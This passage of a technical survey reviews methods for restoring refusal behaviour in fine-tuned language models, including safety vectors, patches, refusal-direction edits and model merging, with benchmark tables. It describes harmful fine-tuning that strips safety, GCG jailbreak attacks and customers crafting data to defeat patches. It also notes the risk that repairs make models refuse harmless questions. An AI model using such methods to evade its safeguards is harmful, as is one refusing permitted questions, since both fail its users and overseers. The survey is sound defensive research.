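Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming tasks, and GSM8K's math problems. They made the unsafe copy with 100 harmful questions and answers, and added the safety vector to every model at a strength of 0.5. Averaged over the five datasets and three outside collections of harmful questions, adding the vector lowered the harmful score from 18.6% to 5.1% for models trained with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models, matching the original aligned model's 1.5%.

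The 5.1% figure includes an extra step called DARE, which resets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and divides the rest by 0.7 to keep their expected total the same. This is meant to leave fewer changes that work against the safety vector. Without DARE, the LoRA average was 6.2%. DARE made no consistent difference after full fine-tuning.

Results were weaker on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions written by Bhardwaj and colleagues. RESTA without DARE lowered the average harmful score from 33.6% to 13.2% after LoRA training and from 22.2% to 4.7% after full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2% for the aligned model. The LoRA model trained on programming still scored 20.9%. The weaker results are a little surprising because the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from CatQA, which should have made the test easier. RESTA also worked less well in other languages. On a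 Chinese translation of CatQA, the average score of two LoRA models fell only from 55.1% to 37.8%.

The repair reduced task performance only slightly. After LoRA training, it left math accuracy at 26.4% and lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 15.9% to 14.6%. Across the five tasks, it lowered scores by an average of 2.4% in relative terms after LoRA training and 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

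### Keeping the part of the vector that concerns safety

A safety vector also contains changes unrelated to safety, such as the −0.1 in the two-weight example. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed how damaging these can be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on jailbreak prompts, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful requests from 87% to 98%. But its score fell from 68.3% to 20.0% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and from 81.7% to 35.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. They then extracted a part of this change and added it to the original model. The refusal rate again rose to 98%, but the BBH and IFEval scores stayed close to their original levels, at 68.5% and 81.9%.

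Their method, low-rank safety subspace fusion (LSSF), makes an unsafe copy as RESTA does, using 500 harmful questions and answers. It then runs 128 other harmful questions, paired with refusals, through the aligned model and records the outputs of each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in these outputs. LSSF keeps the strongest r of them as the columns of a matrix U and adds

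α·U·Uᵀ·δ

to the fine-tuned weights, where δ is the safety vector for that matrix and α is the strength. Multiplying by UUᵀ removes every part of δ that lies outside the chosen directions. If LSSF kept only the first direction in the two-weight example, the vector would become (0.8, 0), and the repair would no longer lower the task weight. An optional weighting gives the strongest directions more influence.

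The number of directions LSSF keeps varies by matrix, because some matrices concentrate their response to harmful questions in fewer directions than others. LSSF gives each direction a share pᵢ, its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. It then keeps enough directions to reach a set fraction of the total entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Suppose three directions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first accounts for only 31% of the entropy, and the first two for 71%. A 50% threshold would therefore keep two directions, whereas the same threshold applied to the shares themselves would keep only the first, because entropy gives weaker directions relatively more weight.

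LoX and LSSF both keep a low-rank part of a safety vector. LoX keeps the vector's largest components, while LSSF keeps directions that are active when the aligned model refuses harmful questions.

Zhou and colleagues give a proof that these directions exclude changes harmful to general ability, but they assume that such changes cannot be prominent in the model's response to harmful questions. That assumption is close to the conclusion. A model also uses grammar and general knowledge to answer harmful questions, so the main directions probably include some ordinary language processing. The results on BBH and IFEval are better evidence that the method works.

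LSSF also restored refusals with little effect on task performance. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by topic, with harmful examples mixed into the data. The model then refused only 4% of AdvBench's requests. LSSF raised this to 100%, while task accuracy rose from 63% to 64%. After full fine-tuning on Chinese medical conversations, LSSF raised refusals from 11% to 99%. The model's BLEU score, which measures the word sequences its answers share with reference answers, fell from 0.44 to 0.42.

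RESTA did much worse on the same Yahoo Answers model. It raised refusals on AdvBench to only 33% and cut task accuracy to 25%. Zhou and colleagues ran it at a strength of 1, twice its developers' setting, so the comparison probably overstates LSSF's advantage. They also did not test how often the repaired models refused harmless questions, although any method that strengthens refusals is likely to make this more common.

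### Deriving and scaling the vector differently

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EnchTable*, try to obtain a cleaner vector from the start. In ordinary fine-tuning, the effect of changing one weight depends on the other weights. EnchTable instead trains the unsafe copy with a linear approximation of the model,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

where θ₀ is the aligned model's weights and f(x; θ) is the output for input x. In this approximation, the effects of separate weight changes simply add up, so a safety vector should interfere less with other changes. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) gives some support for this. In its experiments on image models, linearized versions were better than ordinary ones at removing a task by subtraction, which is how a safety vector removes harmful behavior. But the repaired language model is not linear, so a cleaner vector does not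 guarantee a clean repair.

EnchTable then adjusts the strength in two ways. It first multiplies the vector by

β·‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ_safe‖

where Δ_safe is the safety vector, Δ_task is the fine-tuned model minus the pretrained one, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a change. The default β of 0.1 makes the safety vector one-tenth the size of the task change. Next, EnchTable calculates an interference score s for each layer from the overlap between the main directions of the two changes and multiplies that layer's vector by e⁻ˢ. A layer with no overlap gets the full amount, while a layer with a score of 1 gets 37% of it.

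Wu and colleagues tested this on three publicly available models built on Llama-3-8B. The table shows average harmful scores on four sets of harmful questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned version, scored 3.0%.

| Model | No repair | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Math | 47.1% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Medical | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.9% |

RESTA did better than EnchTable on the programming model but made the medical model almost three times as likely to give harmful answers. It also reduced the math model's accuracy from 59.7% to 44.3%. A version of EnchTable that edits only the feed-forward layers did better than the full version on all three models. With this version, the models' harmful scores were 1.9%, 0.6% and 0.2%, and the medical model's accuracy on exam questions was 73.8%, compared with 73.7% before the repair.

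The medical result shows the risk of applying a safety vector to a model that is still mostly safe. EnchTable's scaling may have helped here by keeping the repair in proportion to the fine-tuning change. But the size of that change only roughly indicates how much safety a model has lost. A long run on harmless math problems could change the weights more than a short run on harmful data, and EnchTable would then apply a stronger repair to the math-trained model even though it is safer.

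### Learning one patch for many models

RESTA, LSSF and EnchTable each derive their vectors from a single unsafe copy of the model. A fine-tuning service has to repair models with many kinds and degrees of damage, and one copy may not represent them well. *TRACE* (Li, He et al., 2026) instead trains a correction on a model while its safety is getting worse.

TRACE's correction, or patch, is a pair of LoRA matrices for each linear layer. The provider starts with the aligned model and a patch that has no effect, and then alternates between two phases:

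- In the first phase, TRACE turns the patch off and updates the model's own weights, θ, on one batch of harmful answers and one batch of ordinary tasks. This simulates a step of a customer's fine-tuning.
- In the second phase, TRACE freezes θ, turns the patch on and updates only the patch, φ, on a batch of harmful questions with refusals and a batch of ordinary tasks.

The two updates are

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η₁·∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers, tasks)

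φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η₂·∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals, tasks)

where L is the usual training loss and η₁ and η₂ are learning rates. The first gradient is with respect to the model's weights and the second is with respect to the patch. The simulated damage builds up throughout training, so the patch has to work on a lightly damaged model at first and on a badly damaged one later. At the end, the provider keeps the patch and discards the damaged model.

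TAR also simulates harmful fine-tuning, but it uses the result to change the model before release. TRACE leaves the original model unchanged and adds the patch to each customer's model after fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues trained a patch for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, each paired with the same one-sentence refusal, and 5,000 ordinary instructions. Training ran for ten passes through the data and took about 21 minutes on eight data-center GPUs. Adding the patch to a customer's model took less than half a second.

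Parts of the procedure were also removed to see which ones mattered. The table shows how often a damaged model answered harmful requests safely after each repair.

| Training procedure | Safe answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 9.6% | 68.3% |
| Patch trained only on the aligned model | 16.0% | 65.9% |
| Patch trained only on the final damaged model | 9.0% | 66.4% |
| No ordinary tasks in the first phase | 2.9% | 24.7% |
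| No ordinary tasks in the second phase | 5.1% | 24.7% |
| Full TRACE | 100% | 68.0% |

Both patches trained on a single version of the model nearly failed, which supports training on a changing one. Removing ordinary tasks from either phase made models repeat the same tokens and lowered their MMLU scores to the level of random guessing. In Li and colleagues' wider comparison with other repairs, at least 94% of answers after TRACE were safe in every setting.

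These results mostly concern clearly harmful requests. Li and colleagues leave borderline questions, including the risk of refusing too much, to later work. This is a significant gap, since the patch was trained on only one stock refusal and on no harmless questions chosen to sound dangerous. They also did not test the patch against customers who design their data to defeat it. Such customers could not see the patch, but they could submit several fine-tuning jobs and compare the results.

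### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces spectral refusal alignment (SPECTRA), which uses the aligned model's refusal direction to edit the fine-tuned model's weights. The method does not need an unsafe copy of the model.

The method first runs harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and records the inputs X to a weight matrix W. It applies singular value decomposition to the outputs, WX, and keeps the main directions as the columns of a matrix U. The product Π = UUᵀ then projects any output onto these directions. This is nearly the same calculation as in LSSF, but SPECTRA uses it to limit a refusal direction instead of a safety vector. The new weights are

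W′ = W + α·r·rᵀ·Π·W

where r is the aligned model's refusal direction and α is the strength. If the original matrix gives an output h for some input, the edited one gives

h′ = h + α·(rᵀΠh)·r

The quantity in parentheses measures how far the output points along the refusal direction after the projection. If r has length 1 and α is 0.5, SPECTRA adds 2 units of the refusal direction for a harmful prompt where this quantity is 4, but only 0.1 for a harmless prompt where it is 0.2. The edit therefore amplifies a refusal signal that the layer already produces, without a separate classifier to detect harmful prompts.

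Chhabra and colleagues argue that the projection makes the edit act mainly on harmful inputs, because it keeps the directions most active on harmful prompts. Their settings cast doubt on this. For Llama-2, they kept 2,096 of 4,096 directions in the medical and financial models and 3,096 in the legal one. A space that large probably includes much of what the model uses for harmless text. The method also chooses these directions without comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones.

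The choice of refusal direction may matter more. Chhabra and colleagues found that, at the last token of the prompt, rᵀΠh was much larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones when they used the aligned model's direction, but the difference was small when they used a direction from the fine-tuned model. In a preliminary test on the medical Llama, they wrote each direction into the weights without the projection, then attacked the model with GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that get past refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 4% with the aligned model's direction, but only to 25% with the fine-tuned model's own.

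They also found that the edited layer's output along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker in the fine-tuned model than in the aligned one, and that nearly all of this loss came from earlier layers. SPECTRA therefore compensates for the weakened signal without reversing the changes that weakened it. The partial loss fits Guo and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning leaves much of the refusal signal intact. It also suggests that SPECTRA might do little for a model that has lost the signal altogether.

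The main tests used publicly available models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT. The table shows the success rate of GCG attacks and how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful questions about its own field.

| Model | GCG, before → after | Harmful questions in its field, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama-2, legal | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
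| Llama-2, financial | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, financial | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

The questions about each model's field are the most relevant to a business, and SPECTRA improved the models' results on them without using any safety data from that field. However, the legal and financial question sets are new. Chhabra and colleagues generated them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and selected the final 201 legal and 142 financial questions by hand. The three Llama models answered no ordinary harmful requests without a jailbreak even before SPECTRA, so they needed no repair there. The financial Gemma model answered 21% of these requests before SPECTRA and none afterward.

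Scores on tests of medical, legal and financial knowledge changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points. The largest loss in general ability was five points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, for the financial Gemma model. On 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, the false refusal rate changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, while ROSI, another method that writes a refusal direction into the weights, raised it by 5.7 to 9.5 points. Alpaca is an easy test of false refusals because few of its instructions sound dangerous. A hospital would care more about false refusals of questions on lethal doses or drug interactions, which a model could easily mistake for harmful ones.

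### Choosing the strength

The RESTA experiments used a strength of 0.5 for every model. In a test of one Chinese-language model, performance stayed close to its original level up to a strength of 1, which restored safety to about the aligned model's level. Li and colleagues found a much worse trade-off when they used a single strength for two customers' models. Raising it until 74.4% of answers from the harmful customer's model were safe cut the harmless customer's summarization score from 50.4% to 6.3%.

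A strength that suits one model can therefore ruin another. Adding a safety vector also does not always make a model safer, as RESTA's result on the medical Llama shows. In a real network, a large enough change can disrupt the processing that refusals depend on. The two-weight example does not capture this, because its safety weight keeps rising with the strength.

SPECTRA needs particularly careful tuning. Chhabra and colleagues set α for the attention layers to between 0.07 and 0.1 in the Llama models and 0.01 in the Gemma models, and also chose the number of directions separately. They tested a range of strengths on the medical Llama by measuring GCG success, which is also one of their main results. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from choosing settings that suit the test. It would be fairer to choose the strength on one set of harmful questions, report results on another,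 and check the customer's task separately.

LSSF has two settings, the entropy threshold and the weight on the strongest directions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, raising either increased refusals with only a slight loss on the task, so the exact values seem to matter less. TRACE avoids the choice by training the patch at the strength the provider will use. This saves work for each customer, but a provider would still need to test the finished models, because no patch can cover every customer's data.

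### What each method needs

All five methods need an aligned checkpoint and some harmful material at the preparation stage.

| Method | Models needed for preparation | Harmful material | Work for each fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | aligned model | 100 questions with harmful answers | add the vector |
| LSSF | aligned model | 500 questions with harmful answers, 128 with refusals | add the reduced vector |
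| EnchTable | aligned model | questions with harmful answers | compare with the pretrained model, rescale each layer, add the vector |
| TRACE | aligned model | 5,000 questions, with both harmful answers and refusals | add the patch |
| SPECTRA | aligned model | harmful prompts, no harmful answers | record activations, choose the strength, edit the weights |

A company can apply a finished RESTA or LSSF vector, or a TRACE patch, without the aligned checkpoint or harmful data. A model's publisher could therefore prepare the vector or patch once and distribute it to everyone who fine-tunes the model. With SPECTRA, the company has to run harmful prompts through its own model, but nobody has to train an unsafe copy, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

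None of these methods requires the customer's training data, which matters when that data is confidential. But the correction has to match the model's architecture and should come from the same original weights. A fine-tuning service can easily meet these conditions because it knows which weights each model started from. It can be harder for a company that downloads a model somebody else has fine-tuned or merged, because the model's description may not identify the original checkpoint.

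## Merging with the aligned model or projecting toward it

A company that still has the aligned model it started from can repair its fine-tuned model without making an unsafe copy or finding a refusal direction. The fine-tuned weights are the aligned weights plus a change, so undoing part of that change should restore some of the lost safety. Averaging the two models undoes the same share of the change in every weight. Other methods try to find the layers or individual weights responsible for the damage and undo the change only there.

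### Averaging the two models

A weighted average of the two models is

α·θ_ft + (1 − α)·θ_aligned = θ_aligned + α·(θ_ft − θ_aligned)

The right-hand side shows that averaging multiplies the fine-tuning change by α. In RESTA's two-weight example, the first weight represents safety and the second represents the task. An equal average of the aligned model (2.0, 1.0) and the fine-tuned model (1.5, 1.8) recovers half the lost safety and gives up half the task gain. Raising α to 0.7 gives (1.65, 1.56), which recovers 30% of the lost safety and keeps 70% of the task gain. These two shares add up to 100% anywhere on the straight line between the two models.

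In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues proposed repairing safety without safety data by merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Publishers rarely share the safety data they used, and the data outsiders can get is usually worse. Merging avoids this problem because the aligned weights already reflect training on the publisher's data.

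Real models do better than the straight line predicts. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of merge with their own method. They fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA, separately on GSM8K (math problems) and PubMedQA (biomedical research questions), then merged all the parameters of each fine-tuned model with those of the original chat model. To measure safety, they used a classifier to count harmful answers to DirectHarm, a collection of harmful requests.

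For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on math raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.2% and the harmful score from 11.3% to 28.3%. Merging lowered these to 77.1% and 13.5%, keeping 74% of the task gain and recovering 87% of the lost safety. The table gives both percentages for all eight runs, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Task | Task gain kept | Lost safety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
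| Llama-2-7B-Chat | math | 69% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | biomedical | 53% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | math | 74% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | biomedical | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | math | 93% | 111% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | biomedical | 82% | 108% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | math | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | biomedical | 79% | 88% |

A figure above 100% means the merged model was safer than the original. The two shares add up to more than 100% in every run, though only slightly for Qwen-2.5 on math.

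The likely reason is that behavior does not change in proportion to the weights. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the term "safety basin" for the region around a model's weights in which the model stays safe. If fine-tuning moves a model just past the edge of its basin, going halfway back can restore nearly all of its refusals. Task performance can also level off, with most of the benefit coming from the first half of the fine-tuning change. Suppose the two-weight model refuses reliably whenever its safety weight is at least 1.7, and its task score stops improving once its task weight reaches 1.4. The equal average, (1.75, 1.4), would be as safe as the aligned model and as good at the task as the fine-tuned one. But if the edge of the basin were at 1.9, the same average would be unsafe.

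Averaging can also help a specialist model that never had safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, by Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, interpolates between two weight changes, one from training on a technical field and one from alignment. The researchers report that this makes the specialist model safer while preserving its usefulness, and they built a method called MergeAlign on this finding.

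### Projecting the update

An average shrinks useful changes as much as damaging ones. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to separate them by comparing the fine-tuning update with the change that alignment made. For each weight matrix that LoRA modifies, they compute

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The unaligned weights usually come from the base model, the version that the publisher released before training it to chat and refuse. Safe LoRA then projects the update ΔW onto the space that V spans:

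ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ·ΔW

The method projects only some updates, because projection also removes useful changes. It treats ΔW and ΔW′ as long vectors, measures their cosine similarity, and replaces the update only if the similarity is below a threshold. A low similarity means most of the update lies outside the space of the alignment change, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign of danger.

Computing the inverse took about two seconds per matrix, so the main experiments use a shortcut that is about 250 times faster:

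C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, with ΔW′ = C·ΔW

Here ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The table shows results for LoRA fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase. The ability score is MT-Bench, out of 10, for the purely harmful data and Alpaca. For dialogue summaries, it is Rouge-1, which measures the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

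| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Ability, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 95.8% → 3.0% | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | 45.5% → 8.8% | 50.7% → 49.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 86.7% → 6.7% | 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful examples | 94.9% → 6.4% | 5.85 → 5.05 |
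| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 dialogue summaries, 100 harmful examples | 20.6% → 10.3% | 49.4% → 49.0% |

The dialogue task is the most informative because the original Llama-2 scored only 34% on it, so fine-tuning produced a real gain for the repair to preserve. Safe LoRA kept nearly all of that gain while projecting only seven of the model's 64 LoRA matrices. For Llama-3, it had to project about 35% of the matrices. Projecting more matrices generally reduced performance on the task.

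The Alpaca result is less dramatic than it looks. On GPT-4's five-point scale, the undefended model's average harmfulness was 2.25, compared with 4.66 after fine-tuning on purely harmful data, so many of the answers without a refusal phrase must have been fairly mild. Safe LoRA reduced the average to 1.09. It also easily beat mixing safety examples into the training data, which left 80% of answers without a refusal, but Hsu and colleagues used only about ten safety examples against some 50,000 from Alpaca. On the dialogue task, where the proportions were less lopsided, mixing in safety examples left 10.3% of answers without a refusal for Llama-2 and 8.5% for Llama-3, about the same as Safe LoRA.

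### Why projection works is unclear

Projection keeps the part of an update that lies along the alignment change, whether the update extends that change or reverses it. Suppose alignment had moved only the safety weight in the two-weight example. The fine-tuning change of (−0.5, 0.8) would then project to (−0.5, 0). The repaired model would be (1.5, 1.0), which removes the task gain but leaves the safety damage unrepaired.

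The similarity test has the same limitation. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses the sign of C·ΔW, so their similarity stays the same. The test can therefore detect an update unrelated to alignment, but it gives an update that exactly undoes alignment the same score as one that strengthens it.

If V is a square matrix with an inverse, the exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, gives the identity matrix, and projection changes nothing. Yet in the test on 100 harmful examples, the exact version reduced Llama-2's average harmfulness to 1.18. Either V had no inverse, so some directions were missing from it, or rounding errors distorted the calculation.

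A simpler explanation for the shortcut's success is that it may mostly reset the selected matrices to their aligned values, which would make Safe LoRA a selective kind of averaging. Unlike a true projection, C also rescales the update by an amount that depends on the size of V. If V consisted of a single direction with a strength of 0.1, C would multiply the part of the update along that direction by 0.1 and remove everything else, so even an update wholly inside the "safe" space would lose nine-tenths of its size.

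The results on purely harmful data fit this reading. Hsu and colleagues projected every matrix in that experiment, and the repaired Llama-2 was almost indistinguishable from the original chat model. Both responded to 3.03% of the requests without a refusal phrase, and their MT-Bench scores were 6.34 and 6.31. The rate was also 3.03% when they repaired a model that had been fully fine-tuned on the same data. Using a deliberately misaligned copy instead of the base model to calculate V made very little difference. A full reset would produce the same pattern, but the main experiments do not include one for comparison.

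*CSULoRA* (2026) argues that hard projection may discard everything outside the chosen space, including changes the task needs. It divides each LoRA update into four blocks by whether the update's input and output directions lie in the space of the alignment change. It keeps the block where both do and shrinks the other three, while staying as close as possible overall to the original update. This interferes less with the task than hard projection does, but it still treats movement along the alignment change as safe in either direction.

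### Merging only the layers that fail the test

SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's shortcut and similarity test but repairs the layers that fail in another way. Instead of projecting their updates, it merges them with the corresponding updates from a safer model:

ΔW_merged = α·ΔW_f + (1 − α)·ΔW_s, if cos(ΔW_f, C·ΔW_f) < τ

In this rule, ΔW_f is the LoRA update from the customer's task, ΔW_s is the update from the safer model and τ is the threshold. All other layers keep the task update in full. To make the safer model, Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on harmful prompts with safe answers. They tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the version that gave the fewest harmful answers. A provider needs to do this only once for each aligned model, because the result does not depend on the customer's task.

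Suppose τ and α are both 0.7. SafeMERGE leaves a layer with a similarity of 0.8 unchanged. In a layer with a similarity of 0.5, it keeps 70% of the task update and adds 30% of the safety update. The merge adds new safety training as well as weakening the task update, and it can make a model safer than the one it started from.

The table averages the results over the same four models and two tasks.

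| Model | Harmful answers (DirectHarm) | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 12.2% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 23.2% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuned with safety examples in the data | 12.0% | 70.3% |
| All weights merged with the original | 14.1% | 67.0% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.9% | 71.0% |

SafeMERGE was safer than full merging on average and preserved much more of the task gain. The difference was clearest for Qwen-2.5 on math, where full merging cut accuracy from 77.0% to 65.7% and SafeMERGE raised it slightly, to 78.4%. But SafeMERGE differs from the full merge in more than its selection of layers. It merges those layers with a model that has had extra safety training, while the full merge used the ordinary chat model, so some of the improvement in safety surely comes from the extra training.

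Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data did nearly as well, with 12.0% harmful answers and the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. A provider that controls the training run might prefer this simpler method. SafeMERGE is more useful when fine-tuning is already finished.

Results depend heavily on how the layers are chosen. Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting layers by the Euclidean distance between the update and its projection, which is large whenever the update itself is large. Llama-3.1's math accuracy fell to 42.1%, compared with 78.2% for the fine-tuned model and 73.8% for the original, and 17.4% of its answers on DirectHarm were harmful. With cosine similarity, math accuracy was 78.5% and 8.8% of answers were harmful. Merging can therefore also do much worse than the straight line predicts. Layers are trained together, so changing only some of them can make the model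 worse at the task than either of the two merged models.

Cosine similarity avoids this by ignoring the size of an update, but Djuhera and colleagues overstate what it detects. They say layers fail when their updates are perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction. Under their formula, only perpendicular updates can fail, because reversing an update's sign doesn't change its score.

The best thresholds were all between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers illustrate the choice for Qwen-2 with results on DirectHarm, one of the two collections they use to report safety, so the scores in the table may be slightly flattering. On the other collection, by Qi and colleagues, SafeMERGE reduced the average share of harmful answers from 14.3% to 6.9%, a similar proportional drop. But the advantage may not carry over to other settings. In tests reported in *SafeGene* (2026), which proposes a competing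 repair, more than a third of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still succeeded after either Safe LoRA or SafeMERGE was applied.

### Choosing individual weights

A single layer can contain both useful and damaging changes, and methods that work on whole layers have to treat them alike. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, make the choice for each weight separately. Their method, subspace-oriented model fusion (SOMF), starts from the fine-tuning change δ = θ_ft − θ_aligned. When it repairs a single model, the result is

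θ_aligned + λ·(m ⊙ δ)

where λ sets the strength, m is a mask with one entry per weight and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An entry of 1 keeps the fine-tuned change and an entry of 0 returns the weight to its aligned value. In the two-weight example, the mask (0, 1) gives (2.0, 1.8) at full strength, which recovers all of the safety and keeps all of the task gain. No average can do that.

SOMF learns the mask from examples, because nobody knows in advance which weights matter for safety. It uses DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question and adjusts only the mask, leaving both models' weights alone. A strict choice between 0 and 1 would give training no slope to follow, so each entry takes a value in between:

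m = σ((w + log u − log(1 − u))/T)

The trainable number w sets how likely the method is to keep the change, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and T controls how close the entries come to 0 or 1. When u and T are both 0.5, a w of 2 keeps 98% of a change and a w of −2 keeps 2%. The randomness exposes training to different masks. After training, SOMF can use the mask's fractional values as they are or round them to 0 or 1. The paper's text and formula give opposite rounding rules. Only the text's rule, which turns values above 0.5 into 1, fits the rest of the method.

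Yi and colleagues tested SOMF on WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a model trained without refusals. They trained it for safety on 50,000 preference pairs and then fine-tuned copies with LoRA on instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on programming and on math. To measure safety, they used GPT-3.5 to compare each model's answers with those of the original uncensored model. A higher score means that GPT-3.5 chose the tested model's answers more often, and scores can be negative.

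On a sample of CatQA's harmful questions, fine-tuning lowered the safety-trained model's average score from 76.2 to 37.2. SOMF with a rounded mask raised it to 77.1, and RESTA raised it to 52.1. SOMF recovered less on BeaverTails, where fine-tuning had lowered the score from 52.8 to 8.4 and SOMF raised it only to 33.7. The repair had little effect on task performance. Math accuracy went from 10.3% to 10.5%, and the programming score went from 12.8% to 11.7%.

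They repeated the test with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned all of its weights. SOMF with a rounded mask raised the average CatQA score from 20.3 to 43.5, above the model's score of 33.8 before fine-tuning. Math accuracy stayed at about 15%. But the mask does not always help. For the programming model, the BeaverTails score rose from 16.4 to 34.8, but the CatQA score rose only from 11.1 to 19.2.

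SOMF can produce a model safer than both the aligned and fine-tuned models it mixes, because its mask allows a vast number of combinations and it searches them using new safety data. This makes it closer to a second round of safety training, restricted to values between the aligned and fine-tuned weights, than to simple merging. It also requires much more work than averaging, because it has to learn a number for every weight in the fine-tuning change.

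One shared mask can also repair several fine-tuned models while merging them into one. Yi and colleagues averaged the changes from the Chinese, Hindi, English and math models, and the combined model scored 38.5 on CatQA. A rounded mask raised this score to 82.6 but lowered math accuracy from 11.3% to 8.2%. The in-between mask gave a CatQA score of 76.9 and math accuracy of 11.8%.

### Keeping changes within a safety budget

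A threshold or merging weight that suits one customer's data may be wrong for another's. Safe LoRA needed to project 11% of Llama-2's matrices after training on dialogue summaries with some harmful examples, but projected all of them after purely harmful training. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed *Safe Delta* for fine-tuning services, where customers submit datasets of very different sizes and kinds.

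Safe Delta first estimates how much safety the fine-tuning has cost. It then selects which parameter changes to keep, aiming for the most useful set whose total safety loss stays within a limit. If the effects of separate changes simply added up, the problem would be

maximize Σ gainᵢ over the changes kept, with Σ lossᵢ ≤ budget

Suppose three changes improve the task score by 5, 4 and 1 points and reduce safety by 4, 1 and 1 points. With a budget of 2 points of safety loss, the best choice is to keep the last two, for a total gain of 5 points. The first change alone also gains 5 points but exceeds the budget. If fine-tuning had done little damage, nearly every change would fit within the same budget, so the repair adapts to the customer's data without a new setting.

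Finally, Safe Delta adds a compensation vector to reduce the remaining safety loss. It therefore combines selection with the safety-vector approach, since the correction can move weights to values that neither the aligned nor the fine-tuned model had. Lu and colleagues tested it on four datasets under varying settings and report that it consistently preserved safety without reducing the benefit of harmless fine-tuning. The result depends on accurate estimates of safety loss, because an underestimate can make damaging changes appear to fit within the budget.

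Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) propose IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), which removes the fine-tuning changes it identifies as unsafe and then adjusts the ones it keeps. They report that it made models significantly safer after both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Checkpoints, data and shared weights

Every method here needs the aligned checkpoint, but the other requirements differ.

| Method | Models needed besides the fine-tuned one | Safety data | Work for each fine-tuned model |
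|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | aligned | none | choose the weight, average |
| Safe LoRA | aligned, unaligned | none | test each matrix, project some |
| SafeMERGE | aligned, unaligned, safety-tuned | 100 to 2,500 examples, used once | test each layer, merge some |
| SOMF | aligned | pairs of safe and unsafe answers | train a mask |
| Safe Delta | aligned | a way to estimate safety loss | select changes, add the correction |

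Publishers of open models often release both a base and a chat version, which makes Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE easy to apply. SafeMERGE's merging step doesn't need a graphics card. If no base version is available, a company can make an unsafe copy of the chat model, as in RESTA. RESTA's developers avoided the base version because it differs from the chat model in more than safety. This also means that an update can fail the similarity test simply because it is unlike chat training.

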